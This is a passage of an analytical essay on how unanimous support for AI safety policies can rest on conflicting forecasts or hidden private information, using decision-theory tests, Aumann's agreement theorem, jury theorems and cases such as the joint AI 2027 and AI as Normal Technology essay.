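The favorable total for audits also depends on giving the two groups roughly equal weight. It stays positive for every probability of real danger from 0.1 to 0.9 as long as the safety group has between about 24 and 57 percent of the weight. If the safety group counted twice as much as the industry group, its loss when the danger was not real would matter more, and audits would reduce total welfare at the industry group's estimate of 0.1. The verdict against the trigger clause is less sensitive to the weights, since it holds for any share between about 19 and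 81 percent.

The results also depend on how the government packages the policies. If it combined the trigger clause with incident reporting in one bill, the safety group would get +3 if the danger were real and −2 if not, while the industry group would get −2 and +1.5. Both groups would expect to gain if they shared the belief that the danger had a 0.42 probability of being real, so the bill would pass No-Betting Pareto even though one of its two parts fails on its own. Testing each part separately would reveal this, at least when the government could enact one without the other.

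Combining deals can also have the opposite effect. Crès and Tvede point out that a thousand trades between people like Ann and Cai, who share a forecast, would each pass. But if the regulator judged them together with one trade between Bill and Djal, who share the opposite forecast, the whole set could fail No-Betting Pareto, because there is no single belief under which both Ann and Bill would expect to gain. Since one unrelated pair could block everyone else, there is good reason not to combine unrelated deals, but this doesn't help much with a law that applies to everyone.

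### When everyone may be wrong

A state that every party thinks impossible can't make a policy pass the belief-neutral criterion or the all-beliefs test, because every average of their beliefs also gives that state zero probability. But Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler argue that once we admit that each party may be wrong, we can't rule out that they all are. In their example, Amy and Bruce both want to make the following exchange.

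| State | Amy's probability | Bruce's probability | Amy's gain | Bruce's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.375 | −1 | 0 |

Amy gains on average if state 1 is more likely than state 3, and Bruce gains if state 2 is more likely than state 1. Both would gain if the probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 were 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3. But both can gain only if state 2 is more likely than state 3, which neither of them believes, so no average of their beliefs predicts a gain for both. Still, it seems rash to rule out probabilities this close to both of theirs. If we treat each person's belief as an imperfect measurement, the margin of error would often include values that nobody reported.

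Averaging can leave out moderate views. Suppose evaluators are about to test three models. The safety group thinks each has a 0.9 chance of being dangerous, independently of the others, and the industry group thinks the chance is 0.1. Both put the chance of a mixed result, with only some models dangerous, at 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 0.27, so every average of their beliefs gives the same figure. Someone who gave each model an independent 0.5 chance of being dangerous would put it at 0.75. A policy designed for mixed results could therefore look poor under every "reasonable" belief but excellent to someone with this moderate view.

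Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion can miss mistakes that everyone shares, since they designed it to detect harm from disagreement. A planner with good evidence can widen or narrow the range of reasonable beliefs, but this doesn't change the verdict on some options. The original pillow bet wastes $50 whatever the filling, the trigger clause lowers total welfare by 2 whether or not the danger is real, and both groups gain from incident reporting either way. These verdicts would change only if the parties had overlooked a possible state of the world or misjudged what they stood to gain.

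All three tests can give the wrong answer if the experts overlook a bad enough state. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation (2024)* describes an investment that pays 1 in either of two good states and loses 2 in a bad one. Some experts are certain of the first good state, and others are certain of the second. Every expert expects to gain 1, and would still expect that after adopting any other expert's belief. But a decision-maker might conclude from the experts' contradictory beliefs that they know very little. If this raised the decision-maker's own probability for the bad state above 1/3, the decision-maker should decline the investment. Unanimity deserves more trust when there is independent reason to think the experts are competent.

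### Overriding people's beliefs

All three tests can count against a deal that everyone wants, so they can be accused of paternalism. This objection is weakest against No-Betting Pareto, because a policy passes that test only if all the parties want it, and a regulator who applies the test can doubt that a deal is an improvement without banning the deal.

The belief-neutral criterion is more intrusive, because the planner disregards what people want given their own beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe their approach as a limited, "collective" form of paternalism. They would not overrule a lone investor who put too much money into one company, because they cannot tell whether the investor or a worried observer is right. They can object to Joe and Bob's bet without deciding who is right, because on either man's forecast, his own gain is smaller than the other's loss. Even someone who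 objects only to harming others therefore has a reason to object to the bet. They call this loss an externality, although they mention that one of the three disagrees with using the word so broadly.

Their own seat-belt example goes further. Suppose a hundred drivers agree that one of them will crash, but each is sure it will be somebody else. Wearing a belt lowers each driver's welfare by 1 through discomfort and would raise the welfare of the one who crashes by 300. Every driver expects only discomfort from a seat-belt law, so all of them oppose it. But since they agree on the number of crashes, the law raises total welfare by 300 − 100 = 200 under any average of their beliefs. The planner would overrule a unanimous preference even though each belt protects only its wearer. Many people accept seat-belt laws, but those who reject them have reason to distrust a criterion that supports such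 laws so easily.

Duffie's point that choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values creates another problem for the tests. An industry group that puts the probability of danger at 0.1, and values a halt at −3 and the fast track at +1, makes the same choices as one that puts the probability at 0.9 and values them at −1/3 and +9. Both expect a gain of 0.6 from the trigger clause. With the second set of numbers, the clause would pass No-Betting Pareto, because both the industry group and the safety group would gain at a shared belief of 0.9. An industry group that wanted the clause approved could therefore claim to share the safety group's forecast but care greatly about the unlikely case that a model is safe.

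Duffie adds that people's preferences might fit neither description exactly. A rule against trades based on beliefs would then treat almost identical preferences differently. He also asks whether regulators should try to stop a skeptic from betting against a market bubble.

Other evidence can sometimes show whether people are betting or hedging. Brunnermeier and colleagues point to people who invest heavily in their own employer or in closely related companies. These people cannot be hedging, because a hedge would be likely to do well when their employer did badly. They also don't seem to have useful inside knowledge, since they tend to lose money. Mistaken beliefs are therefore the likely explanation.

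Gayer and colleagues give a more general reason for treating beliefs and values differently. Once people know what has happened, their earlier probabilities no longer matter, but their utilities still do. An industry group that values a halt at −3 and one that values it at −1/3 would sign the same clause for the same expected gain. If the evaluators then find a dangerous capability, the first group is in serious trouble, while the second has suffered a minor setback.

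## Can unanimity mislead even when people share values and starting beliefs?

When the parties share their values and give the same probabilities, whatever they all prefer will pass whichever of the three tests a regulator applies. It can still be the wrong choice, because each party may have reached those probabilities from evidence the others have not seen.

### Two white balls

Mongin illustrates this with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (none or two) or odd (one).

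Suppose one ball in ten is white. Before drawing, both people put the chance of an even total at 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, because the total is even only if their balls match. Someone who draws a black ball raises this to 0.9, the chance that the other person's ball is also black. Someone who draws a white ball lowers it to 0.1, the chance that the other person's ball is also white.

Suppose both people say that an even total is unlikely. Only a white ball could have led either of them to say so. An observer who knows how the experiment works can infer that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even. Both people started from the same beliefs and reasoned correctly, but their shared conclusion is false.

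Averaging their probabilities gives 0.1. Geometric pooling also gives 0.1 if the observer pools only the chance of an even total, but it gives the right answer if the observer pools the probabilities of the four possible pairs of draws. Each person assigns zero to any pair in which their own ball is black, so two white balls is the only pair to which both assign a positive probability.

The example also defeats a natural fix for the Pareto principle that Mongin considered and rejected. Under the revised principle, the observer would have to respect a unanimous preference only if people agreed on which outcomes are better and which events are likelier. That excludes the duel and the trigger clause. But if the two people were going to share the winnings from a bet, both would want to bet on an odd total, and the revised principle would require the observer to choose a bet that is certain to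 lose.

Mongin expects this problem whenever people have different private information and have not told each other the probabilities they derive from it, and the observer sees only those probabilities. If each had heard the other's answer, both would have worked out that the other ball was white and changed their answer to an even total.

### Two evaluators and a halt

Suppose two evaluators examine a new AI model. Both initially think there is a 1 percent chance that it is dangerous, and both would halt deployment only if that chance reached 50 percent. They run different tests, and each gets a result that 60 percent of dangerous models would produce but only 2 percent of safe ones. Each result is 30 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 30.

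| Evidence | Odds of danger | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One result | 30 to 99 | 23% |
| Both results | 900 to 99 | 90% |

Each evaluator knows only one result, so both vote against a halt, although anyone who knew both results would vote for a halt. Linear pooling doesn't correct this, because it averages two probabilities of 23 percent and gives 23 percent again.

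A regulator who hears only the two figures of 23 percent can still recover the right answer if they know the evaluators' starting probability. The regulator multiplies the two final odds together and divides once by the starting odds: (30/99)² ÷ (1/99) = 900/99, or about 90 percent. Without the division, the regulator would count the low starting probability twice and get 8 percent.

The starting point can greatly change the verdict. If both evaluators had started at 60 percent and reassuring tests had lowered their estimates to 23 percent, the same method would give about 6 percent. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* describes a similar problem with a medical test. After seeing the result, two experts put the chance that a patient is healthy at 0.9 and 0.8, but someone who hears only these figures can't tell whether the result raised or lowered their estimates.

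Multiplying is right only if the results are independent given whether the model is dangerous. If both evaluators read the same test report, there is only one result to count, and 23 percent is correct. If their tests partly overlap, the answer falls in between, and a halt is justified if the second result, given the first, is still at least 3.3 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, since 30 × 3.3 = 99. Averaging makes more sense when the evaluators have seen all the same evidence and disagree about what it means, because neither has new evidence to add.

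### When people cannot agree to disagree

The evaluators would have noticed the problem if they had talked to each other. A theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) is about where such conversations lead. If two people have the same prior for an event, and their posteriors are common knowledge, then the posteriors must be equal. A prior is the probability a person gives the event before receiving any private evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Common knowledge means both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

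The proof starts from the fact that each person's evidence narrows the possible states to a smaller set. The smallest set of states that is common knowledge between Rosa and Sam divides exactly into sets that Rosa's evidence might have left her with, and also into sets that Sam's might have left him with. If Rosa's posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in each of her sets, so it must equal the event's probability across the larger set. The same is true of Sam's posterior, so the two are equal.

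Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree, as a version of Aumann's counterexample shows. A model is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, and A and D are dangerous. Rosa learns only which pair the model belongs to, A and B or C and D. Sam learns only whether it is D. The model is in fact A, so Rosa puts the chance of danger at 1/2 and Sam puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure. But Sam thinks the model might be C, in which case Rosa would not know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1. If Sam announces 1/3 and Rosa still says 1/2, he can rule out C and move to 1/2 as well, because if the model were C, Rosa would have learned from his announcement that it was C and therefore safe.

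People may need several rounds like this because different evidence can lead to the same probability. Aumann imagines two people who toss a coin of unknown bias and begin by treating every bias as equally likely. Someone who has seen one head and someone who has seen three heads and a tail would both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. A listener who hears "2/3" may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses at first. Aumann's result implies that if the two keep exchanging their revised probabilities, they will end up agreeing.

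That figure may not reflect everything they know. If half the balls in Mongin's urn were white, each person would put the chance of an even total at 0.5 whatever they drew. They would learn nothing from each other's announcements and would keep agreeing on 0.5, even though their two draws together would settle the question. People can therefore learn more by sharing their evidence than by sharing only their conclusions.

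### What lasting disagreement reveals

The safety group's forecast is 0.9 and the industry group's is 0.1. Each group knows the other's forecast, and both sign the trigger clause anyway. If Aumann's conditions held, the groups would have to settle on a single forecast, and no single forecast would give both of them reason to sign. *Public Disagreement* points out that lasting public disagreement appears to conflict with the assumption of a common prior.

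The groups may have started from different priors. Harsanyi argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities. But he did not think this evidence was conclusive, since people may respect someone's judgement and still suspect them of systematic bias.

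Faulty updating is therefore another explanation. Aumann reports the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson attribute typical disagreements to random influences on belief and to priors on which each person believes they reason better than others. They add that people disapprove of such priors when criticizing others.

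People may also distrust what they hear. When two people tell each other their posteriors, Aumann's theorem applies only if they trust each other. In an experiment reported in *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012), subjects received enough information to reach agreement but kept disagreeing. They made less use of information when they had to infer it from other people's actions than when they saw it directly. If distrust divides two groups, showing them the raw test results may help, but no amount of shared evidence is sure to reconcile people whose priors are far enough apart.

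Even people who trust each other and share a prior can fail to meet Aumann's conditions. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* observes that the usual argument for common priors shows only that rational people update from the same prior, not that they know what that prior is. Two honest groups could then keep disagreeing because neither can tell how much the other has updated on its evidence.

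### Agreed probabilities and private information

The restricted Pareto condition applies to the two evaluators because they agree that the chance of danger is 23 percent. A planner who followed the condition would have to approve the model. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, criticize the condition for this reason and call the problem complementary ignorance, a term Pivato and Mongin introduced earlier.

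In their example, the truth lies in one of four regions. Two individuals and a planner each learn privately that it lies either in region G or in one other region, different for each of them. Each puts the chance of G at 1/4. Both individuals therefore prefer an option that succeeds everywhere except in G, and the condition requires the planner to prefer it too. But if any two of the three shared what they had learned, they would know that the truth was in G, where the option fails.

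The planner has no excuse for this mistake, because applying the condition requires knowing people's beliefs in detail, and those beliefs already show which regions each person has ruled out. Regulators usually consult experts because the experts have seen something the regulator hasn't. A defender who replied that the condition is meant only for opinions people hold before they get any private evidence would therefore exclude most expert consultations.

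Pivato and Tchouante's alternative relies on events whose probabilities are almost objective: people with very different beliefs give them nearly the same probability. Henri Poincaré used this idea to explain how people can agree on the odds of a roulette wheel without understanding exactly how it produces its results. The later digits of an unknown number behave the same way. Suppose one forecaster thinks a number between 0 and 1 is more likely to be high, with a probability density that rises steadily from zero, while another thinks it is more likely to be low, with a density that falls steadily to zero.

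| Digit after the decimal point | Chance that it is 0, if high values are likelier | Chance that it is 0, if low values are likelier |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 19% |
| Second | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Third | 9.91% | 10.09% |

Private information has little effect on people's beliefs about such events. Someone who learned that the number was above 0.5 would think very differently about the first digit but would still put the chance that the tenth digit is 0 at almost exactly 10 percent. So different evidence can't create misleading agreement about the later digits.

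Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to sequences of options that depend on events like these. If everyone prefers one such sequence to another in the limit, the planner must not have the opposite preference. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that a planner meets this condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with no negative weights. This is Harsanyi's conclusion about values, but the condition does not restrict the planner's beliefs. A regulator could give both evaluators' interests equal weight and still put the chance of danger at 90 percent.

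Pivato and Tchouante propose a separate condition for beliefs, which applies when the options have only two outcomes and everyone ranks those outcomes the same way. If people hold single probabilities, this condition makes the planner's probability a weighted average of theirs, so the planner would again arrive at 23 percent. A regulator who expects people to have private evidence can adopt the condition on values without the one on beliefs. The regulator would then need another way to decide how dangerous the model is, and they leave that choice open because they regard it as a question about evidence rather than ethics.

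### Many supporters, one source

Counting shared evidence more than once leads to the opposite error. Suppose ten organizations endorse a halt, and each is right 60 percent of the time whether or not the model is dangerous. If their judgements are independent, each endorsement multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and all ten together multiply them by about 58. If all ten are repeating one evaluation that is right 60 percent of the time, together they multiply the odds by only 1.5.

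Condorcet's jury theorem guarantees near certainty in large groups only if the votes are independent. A secret ballot does not make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another may still see the same evidence or share the same methods, so when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) says this is arguably true of all courtroom juries and many expert panels.

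Suppose a safety report has an 80 percent chance of being sound and a 20 percent chance of being misleading. Each reader reaches the right verdict 70 percent of the time if it is sound and 30 percent of the time if it is misleading, so a single reader is right 62 percent of the time. If readers' errors were independent, a majority of 101 such readers would be right about 99 percent of the time. Because they all read the same report, the majority is right only about 80 percent of the time, and adding more readers does not help. A large group "cannot beat the facts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, because it can cancel out individual misreadings but cannot correct for a misleading report that everyone read.

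Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect in AI models that developers use to judge other models' output. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of effective independent votes is

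*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

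Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the panel also had only about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Across the datasets, giving more weight to the more accurate judges or using a standard statistical alternative closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when Kohli gave these methods access to the correct answers.

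## Does existing agreement on AI safety policy depend on conflicting forecasts?

In the best-documented case, agreement mostly doesn't depend on conflicting forecasts. In November 2025, two teams with very different forecasts published a joint essay that set out what each expected and which policies they both supported. Most other agreements on AI policy consist of a short text and a list of names, so we rarely know why people signed them.

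### Two teams and their forecasts

Both teams were known for work they had published in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

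The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. The idea came from a workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

The AI 2027 team disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what happens later. Both groups use "strong AGI" to mean systems that can do virtually everything humans can, at least as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. On the AI 2027 team, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to keep outperforming the best AI systems in many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 team thought that automating AI research would set off an "intelligence explosion"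 of rapid gains in capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought that bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data would prevent one. The AI 2027 team also thought it essential to solve alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend, because they expected every other means of control to fail as systems became superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor had more confidence in the other means.

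They all expected that, over the next few years, AI would spread gradually and work mostly as a tool. They thought AI systems might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

They also agreed that if strong AGI did arrive within a decade, the world would not be normal and Narayanan and Kapoor's framework would have failed. This helps in judging the agreement because it indicates how Narayanan and Kapoor would react to learning that the other side was right.

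### The joint policies if the other team is right

Spurious unanimity usually requires a disagreement about values as well as one about facts, and the two teams don't obviously disagree about values. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor list assumptions, interpretations of evidence and predictions as parts of a worldview, and add "(possibly) values" at the end. Neither team would lose a product if a regulator halted deployment. If Narayanan and Kapoor accepted Kokotajlo's forecast, they would probably want more oversight, whereas the industry group that signed the trigger clause would want less.

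The Asterisk essay doesn't assign utilities to outcomes, so judging its policies by the three tests takes some guesswork. A policy passes all three tests if each team would gain under both teams' forecasts.

| Joint policy | Value if strong AGI is close | Value if progress is gradual | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers | Outsiders can see danger coming | Outsiders can check products and safety claims | Passes all three tests |
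| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Limits the damage a misaligned system can do | Limits the damage an unreliable system can do | Passes all three for current systems |
| Government expertise in AI | Allows a quick response | Helps officials understand how AI is spreading | Passes all three |
| Research on alignment and control | Essential | Useful, since current systems are misaligned too | Passes all three if the budget is modest |
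| Spreading AI through the economy | Helps defenders prepare, but also pays for more capable systems | The main source of AI's benefits | Passes all three for current systems, unclear for strong AGI |
| Watching for a secret intelligence explosion | Essential | Little use beyond ordinary transparency | Passes all three if it is cheap |

Audits failed the all-beliefs test when the parties were a safety group and an industry group, because the industry group would lose business if the auditors found a danger. They pass here because neither team of researchers would lose business. The result depends on the supporters as well as the policy, so we can't assume that companies' support for audits would be as robust as these researchers' support.

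The two teams may still hope that audits lead to different laws. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to disclose how they use their computing power and independent auditors to verify the disclosures, as a first step towards slowing AI down. The second step is to move computing power away from research on more capable systems. In their example, that research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing power, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They estimate that capping the research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Someone who expected gradual progress would see much less need for the second step.

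The joint essay suggests that the agreement on audits does not depend on each team expecting the auditors to prove it right. Both teams wanted measurements that would show which of their two forecasts was coming true, and they were working together on some. People can disagree about what a test will show and still have the same reason to run it, as long as they are prepared to act on the result.

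Larsen and Dean's example also helps explain how people who fear strong AGI can support spreading AI through the economy, since chips that serve customers are not being used to build more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor support spreading AI because its products bring benefits and help society learn how to handle the risks. Both reasons could be correct.

The agreement on critical systems may not last. The AI 2027 team thinks it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to keep controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. This difference doesn't affect the agreement for now, because the AI 2027 team thinks we are nowhere near that level of assurance.

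Cost matters most for the last policy. Suppose a government office that watches for a secret intelligence explosion costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50 if one occurs. Anyone who puts the chance of one above 2 percent should support the office. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, so they could well put the chance that high. If the office cost 20 instead, the threshold would be 40 percent, and the two teams would probably disagree about whether to fund it. The essay includes no budgets, which makes it easier for them to agree.

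The essay also doesn't propose a pause or a slowdown. Because it was meant to collect points of agreement, it is weak evidence of how often people would still support an AI policy if their forecasts changed. Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground in policy more important than agreement in beliefs. They warn that even policies both sides support will be very hard to put into practice.

### The forecasts a year later

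By late 2026, many benchmarks that had been hard a year earlier were largely solved, as both teams had thought possible. But AI systems had also solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the shared forecast that in early 2029 they would still be unable to discover new science independently. The essay was more accurate about jobs. Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* reported that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT.

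The AI 2027 team changed its mind about timing more than once. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automating the work of software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

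They made a much larger change on November 10. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expected that at some point in 2027 an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. These estimates largely conflicted with the shared forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

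On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They also take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously enough to test for it. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

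The two sides moved further apart on timing, but this had little effect on the policies they had endorsed together. Eight days later, Larsen and Dean put disclosure and audits first in their proposal, and Kapoor and colleagues planned regular evaluations to provide early warnings. If the agreement had depended on the AI 2027 team expecting a slower timeline, the team should have found it less useful by then.

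The two sides openly disagree about slowing AI development, a subject their essay left out. Lifland and colleagues think it is incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they criticize people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe, and would rather make society more resilient.

### Prohibition until there is consensus

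Many more people have signed a 2025 statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute's website lists 134,015 beside the statement, apparently the number of signatures.

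A condition like this could attract both people who expect it to be met within a few years and people who expect it never to be met. The first group might see the prohibition as a short delay before something they want, and the second might see it as a permanent ban. Suppose we compare the prohibition with no prohibition, using invented numbers.

| Supporter | Chance of consensus | Value if consensus arrives | Value if it never does | Expected gain |
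|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayer, who wants safe superintelligence | 0.9 | +1 | −3 | +0.6 |
| Opponent, who wants none at all | 0.1 | +0.2 | +1 | +0.92 |

Both sign this statement, but unlike the trigger clause, it is not a pure bet. The opponent gains either way, because even a temporary delay is better than none, and the delayer gains if the chance of consensus is above 0.75. Both would therefore gain under any shared belief above 0.75, so the statement passes No-Betting Pareto. It fails the all-beliefs test because the delayer has an expected loss of 2.6 under the opponent's forecast. The belief-neutral criterion is inconclusive, because total welfare rises if the chance of consensus is above 0.625 and falls if it is lower.

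The result changes if the opponent fears that an official declaration of safety would legitimize a project that politics might otherwise have stopped. If that fear lowered the opponent's value for a consensus from +0.2 to −3, the payoffs would be the same as for the trigger clause, and no shared forecast would justify both signatures.

The delayer should also care about what happens during the prohibition. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a possible prohibition, which they think could last for decades. They would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit that some existing models already exceed. They would also restrict research on algorithms and require anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips to keep them in monitored facilities. Someone who signed a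 one-sentence statement while imagining a five-year delay may not have agreed to restrictions this strict or this long.

It is also unclear who would announce that scientists had reached a consensus. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that no genuine process exists for forming one on AI policy. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, take on the role, and cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reaches agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting. Until people settle on a process, a signatory who thinks consensus is likely may have in mind a survey in which most AI researchers agree, while one who thinks it impossible may have in mind a report that no serious expert disputes.

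We don't know how many signatories resemble the delayer or the opponent, because they weren't asked when they signed. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they fear losing control of AI. They expect other people to support one because of unemployment, misuse or conflict between states, and none of these reasons contradicts the others.

### Broad coalitions and short texts

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the demand almost word for word, alongside 32 other principles on subjects including shutdown switches, monopolies, children's use of chatbots, and criminal penalties for executives. Its endorsers include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, an institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

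With so many principles, an endorser can accept some for the sake of others. A parents' group may care most about chatbots that form emotional attachments with children, and an actors' union about jobs. These are differences in values or priorities, as in the fruit trade, and they don't require anyone's forecast to be wrong. We can't tell whether the coalition would hold together if the government enacted only a few of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute, the only organization on the list to attach a comment, strongly supported the overall vision but thought some provisions on legal liability and competition needed more work.

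The economists' July 2026 statement "We Must Act Now" is 88 words. It warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", which could bring job losses as well as higher living standards. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of AI and "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days nearly 2,000 had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), which attributes the breadth of support to the text being "tight and vague".

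Several signatories did give reasons. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organizers' announcement, quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI, whereas they had decades to adapt to steam and electricity. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy* reports that Daron Acemoglu signed although he still doubts that AI will move as fast as its promoters claim. He objects to the industry's focus on AGI, which he sees as an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the organizers, had earlier told Fortune (2026) that many of Acemoglu's projections about AI and productivity puzzled him.

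So economists with conflicting forecasts signed the same text, but their agreement does not seem to depend on the conflict. If Korinek is right about speed, Acemoglu has more reason to worry about displaced workers. If Acemoglu is right, Korinek has more time to prepare but no reason to regret starting early. The word "may" also makes the statement compatible with both forecasts. The statement is robust partly because it names no law, budget or institution, so it gives the three tests few results to compare with the status quo.

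For the same reason, some people refused to sign. Noahpinion objected that signatories would later appear to support whatever policies the organizers announced, and thought that the idea of "steering" AI came from Acemoglu's work. Acemoglu has confirmed that he helped revise the text and would not have signed the original version. Another refusal, *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, offers an alternative text that says AI is "likely" to become radically more powerful, which is a stronger forecast than the original's. It drops the call for steering and asks leaders to build the capacity to respond quickly to problems. Because the stronger forecast here comes with a call for less intervention, we should be careful about inferring forecasts from policy positions.

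A more specific proposal could make the economists' agreement depend on conflicting forecasts. *We Must Act Now* (beSpacific, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, in which eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Suppose a bill promised generous payments to displaced workers if unemployment passed some threshold. An economist who expected losses might support the bill because of the payments, while one who expected growth might support it because they expected it never to cost anything. The second economist's support would be sound only if they would still want the payments after unemployment had risen.

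### Rules that some supporters expect never to use

In AI policy, an if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular step if a particular thing happens. AI developers make these commitments in their safety frameworks, for example by promising stronger safeguards before they deploy a model with a named dangerous capability. They are the closest real match to the trigger clause, but the trigger clause gives a developer a fast track if the evaluators find nothing, whereas a typical if-then commitment has no effect in that case.

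Suppose a safety group values such a commitment at +1 if a model triggers it and 0 if none does. A developer values it at −3 if triggered and +0.5 otherwise, because the promise improves its reputation. The developer expects to gain if it puts the chance of triggering below about 14 percent (1/7), and the safety group expects to gain if it puts the chance above zero. Both would expect to gain if they agreed the chance was 10 percent, so the commitment passes No-Betting Pareto. But if the safety group thinks the chance is 90 percent, the commitment fails the all-beliefs test, because the developer's expected loss at that probability is 2.65.

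But a commitment can also replace something stricter. If the safety group gives up a campaign for a binding law in return, a commitment that is never triggered may leave it much worse off than if the campaign had continued. If the group values that outcome at −3, it would need to put the chance of triggering above 75 percent to accept the commitment, while the developer would still need to put it below 14 percent, so their agreement would again depend entirely on conflicting forecasts.

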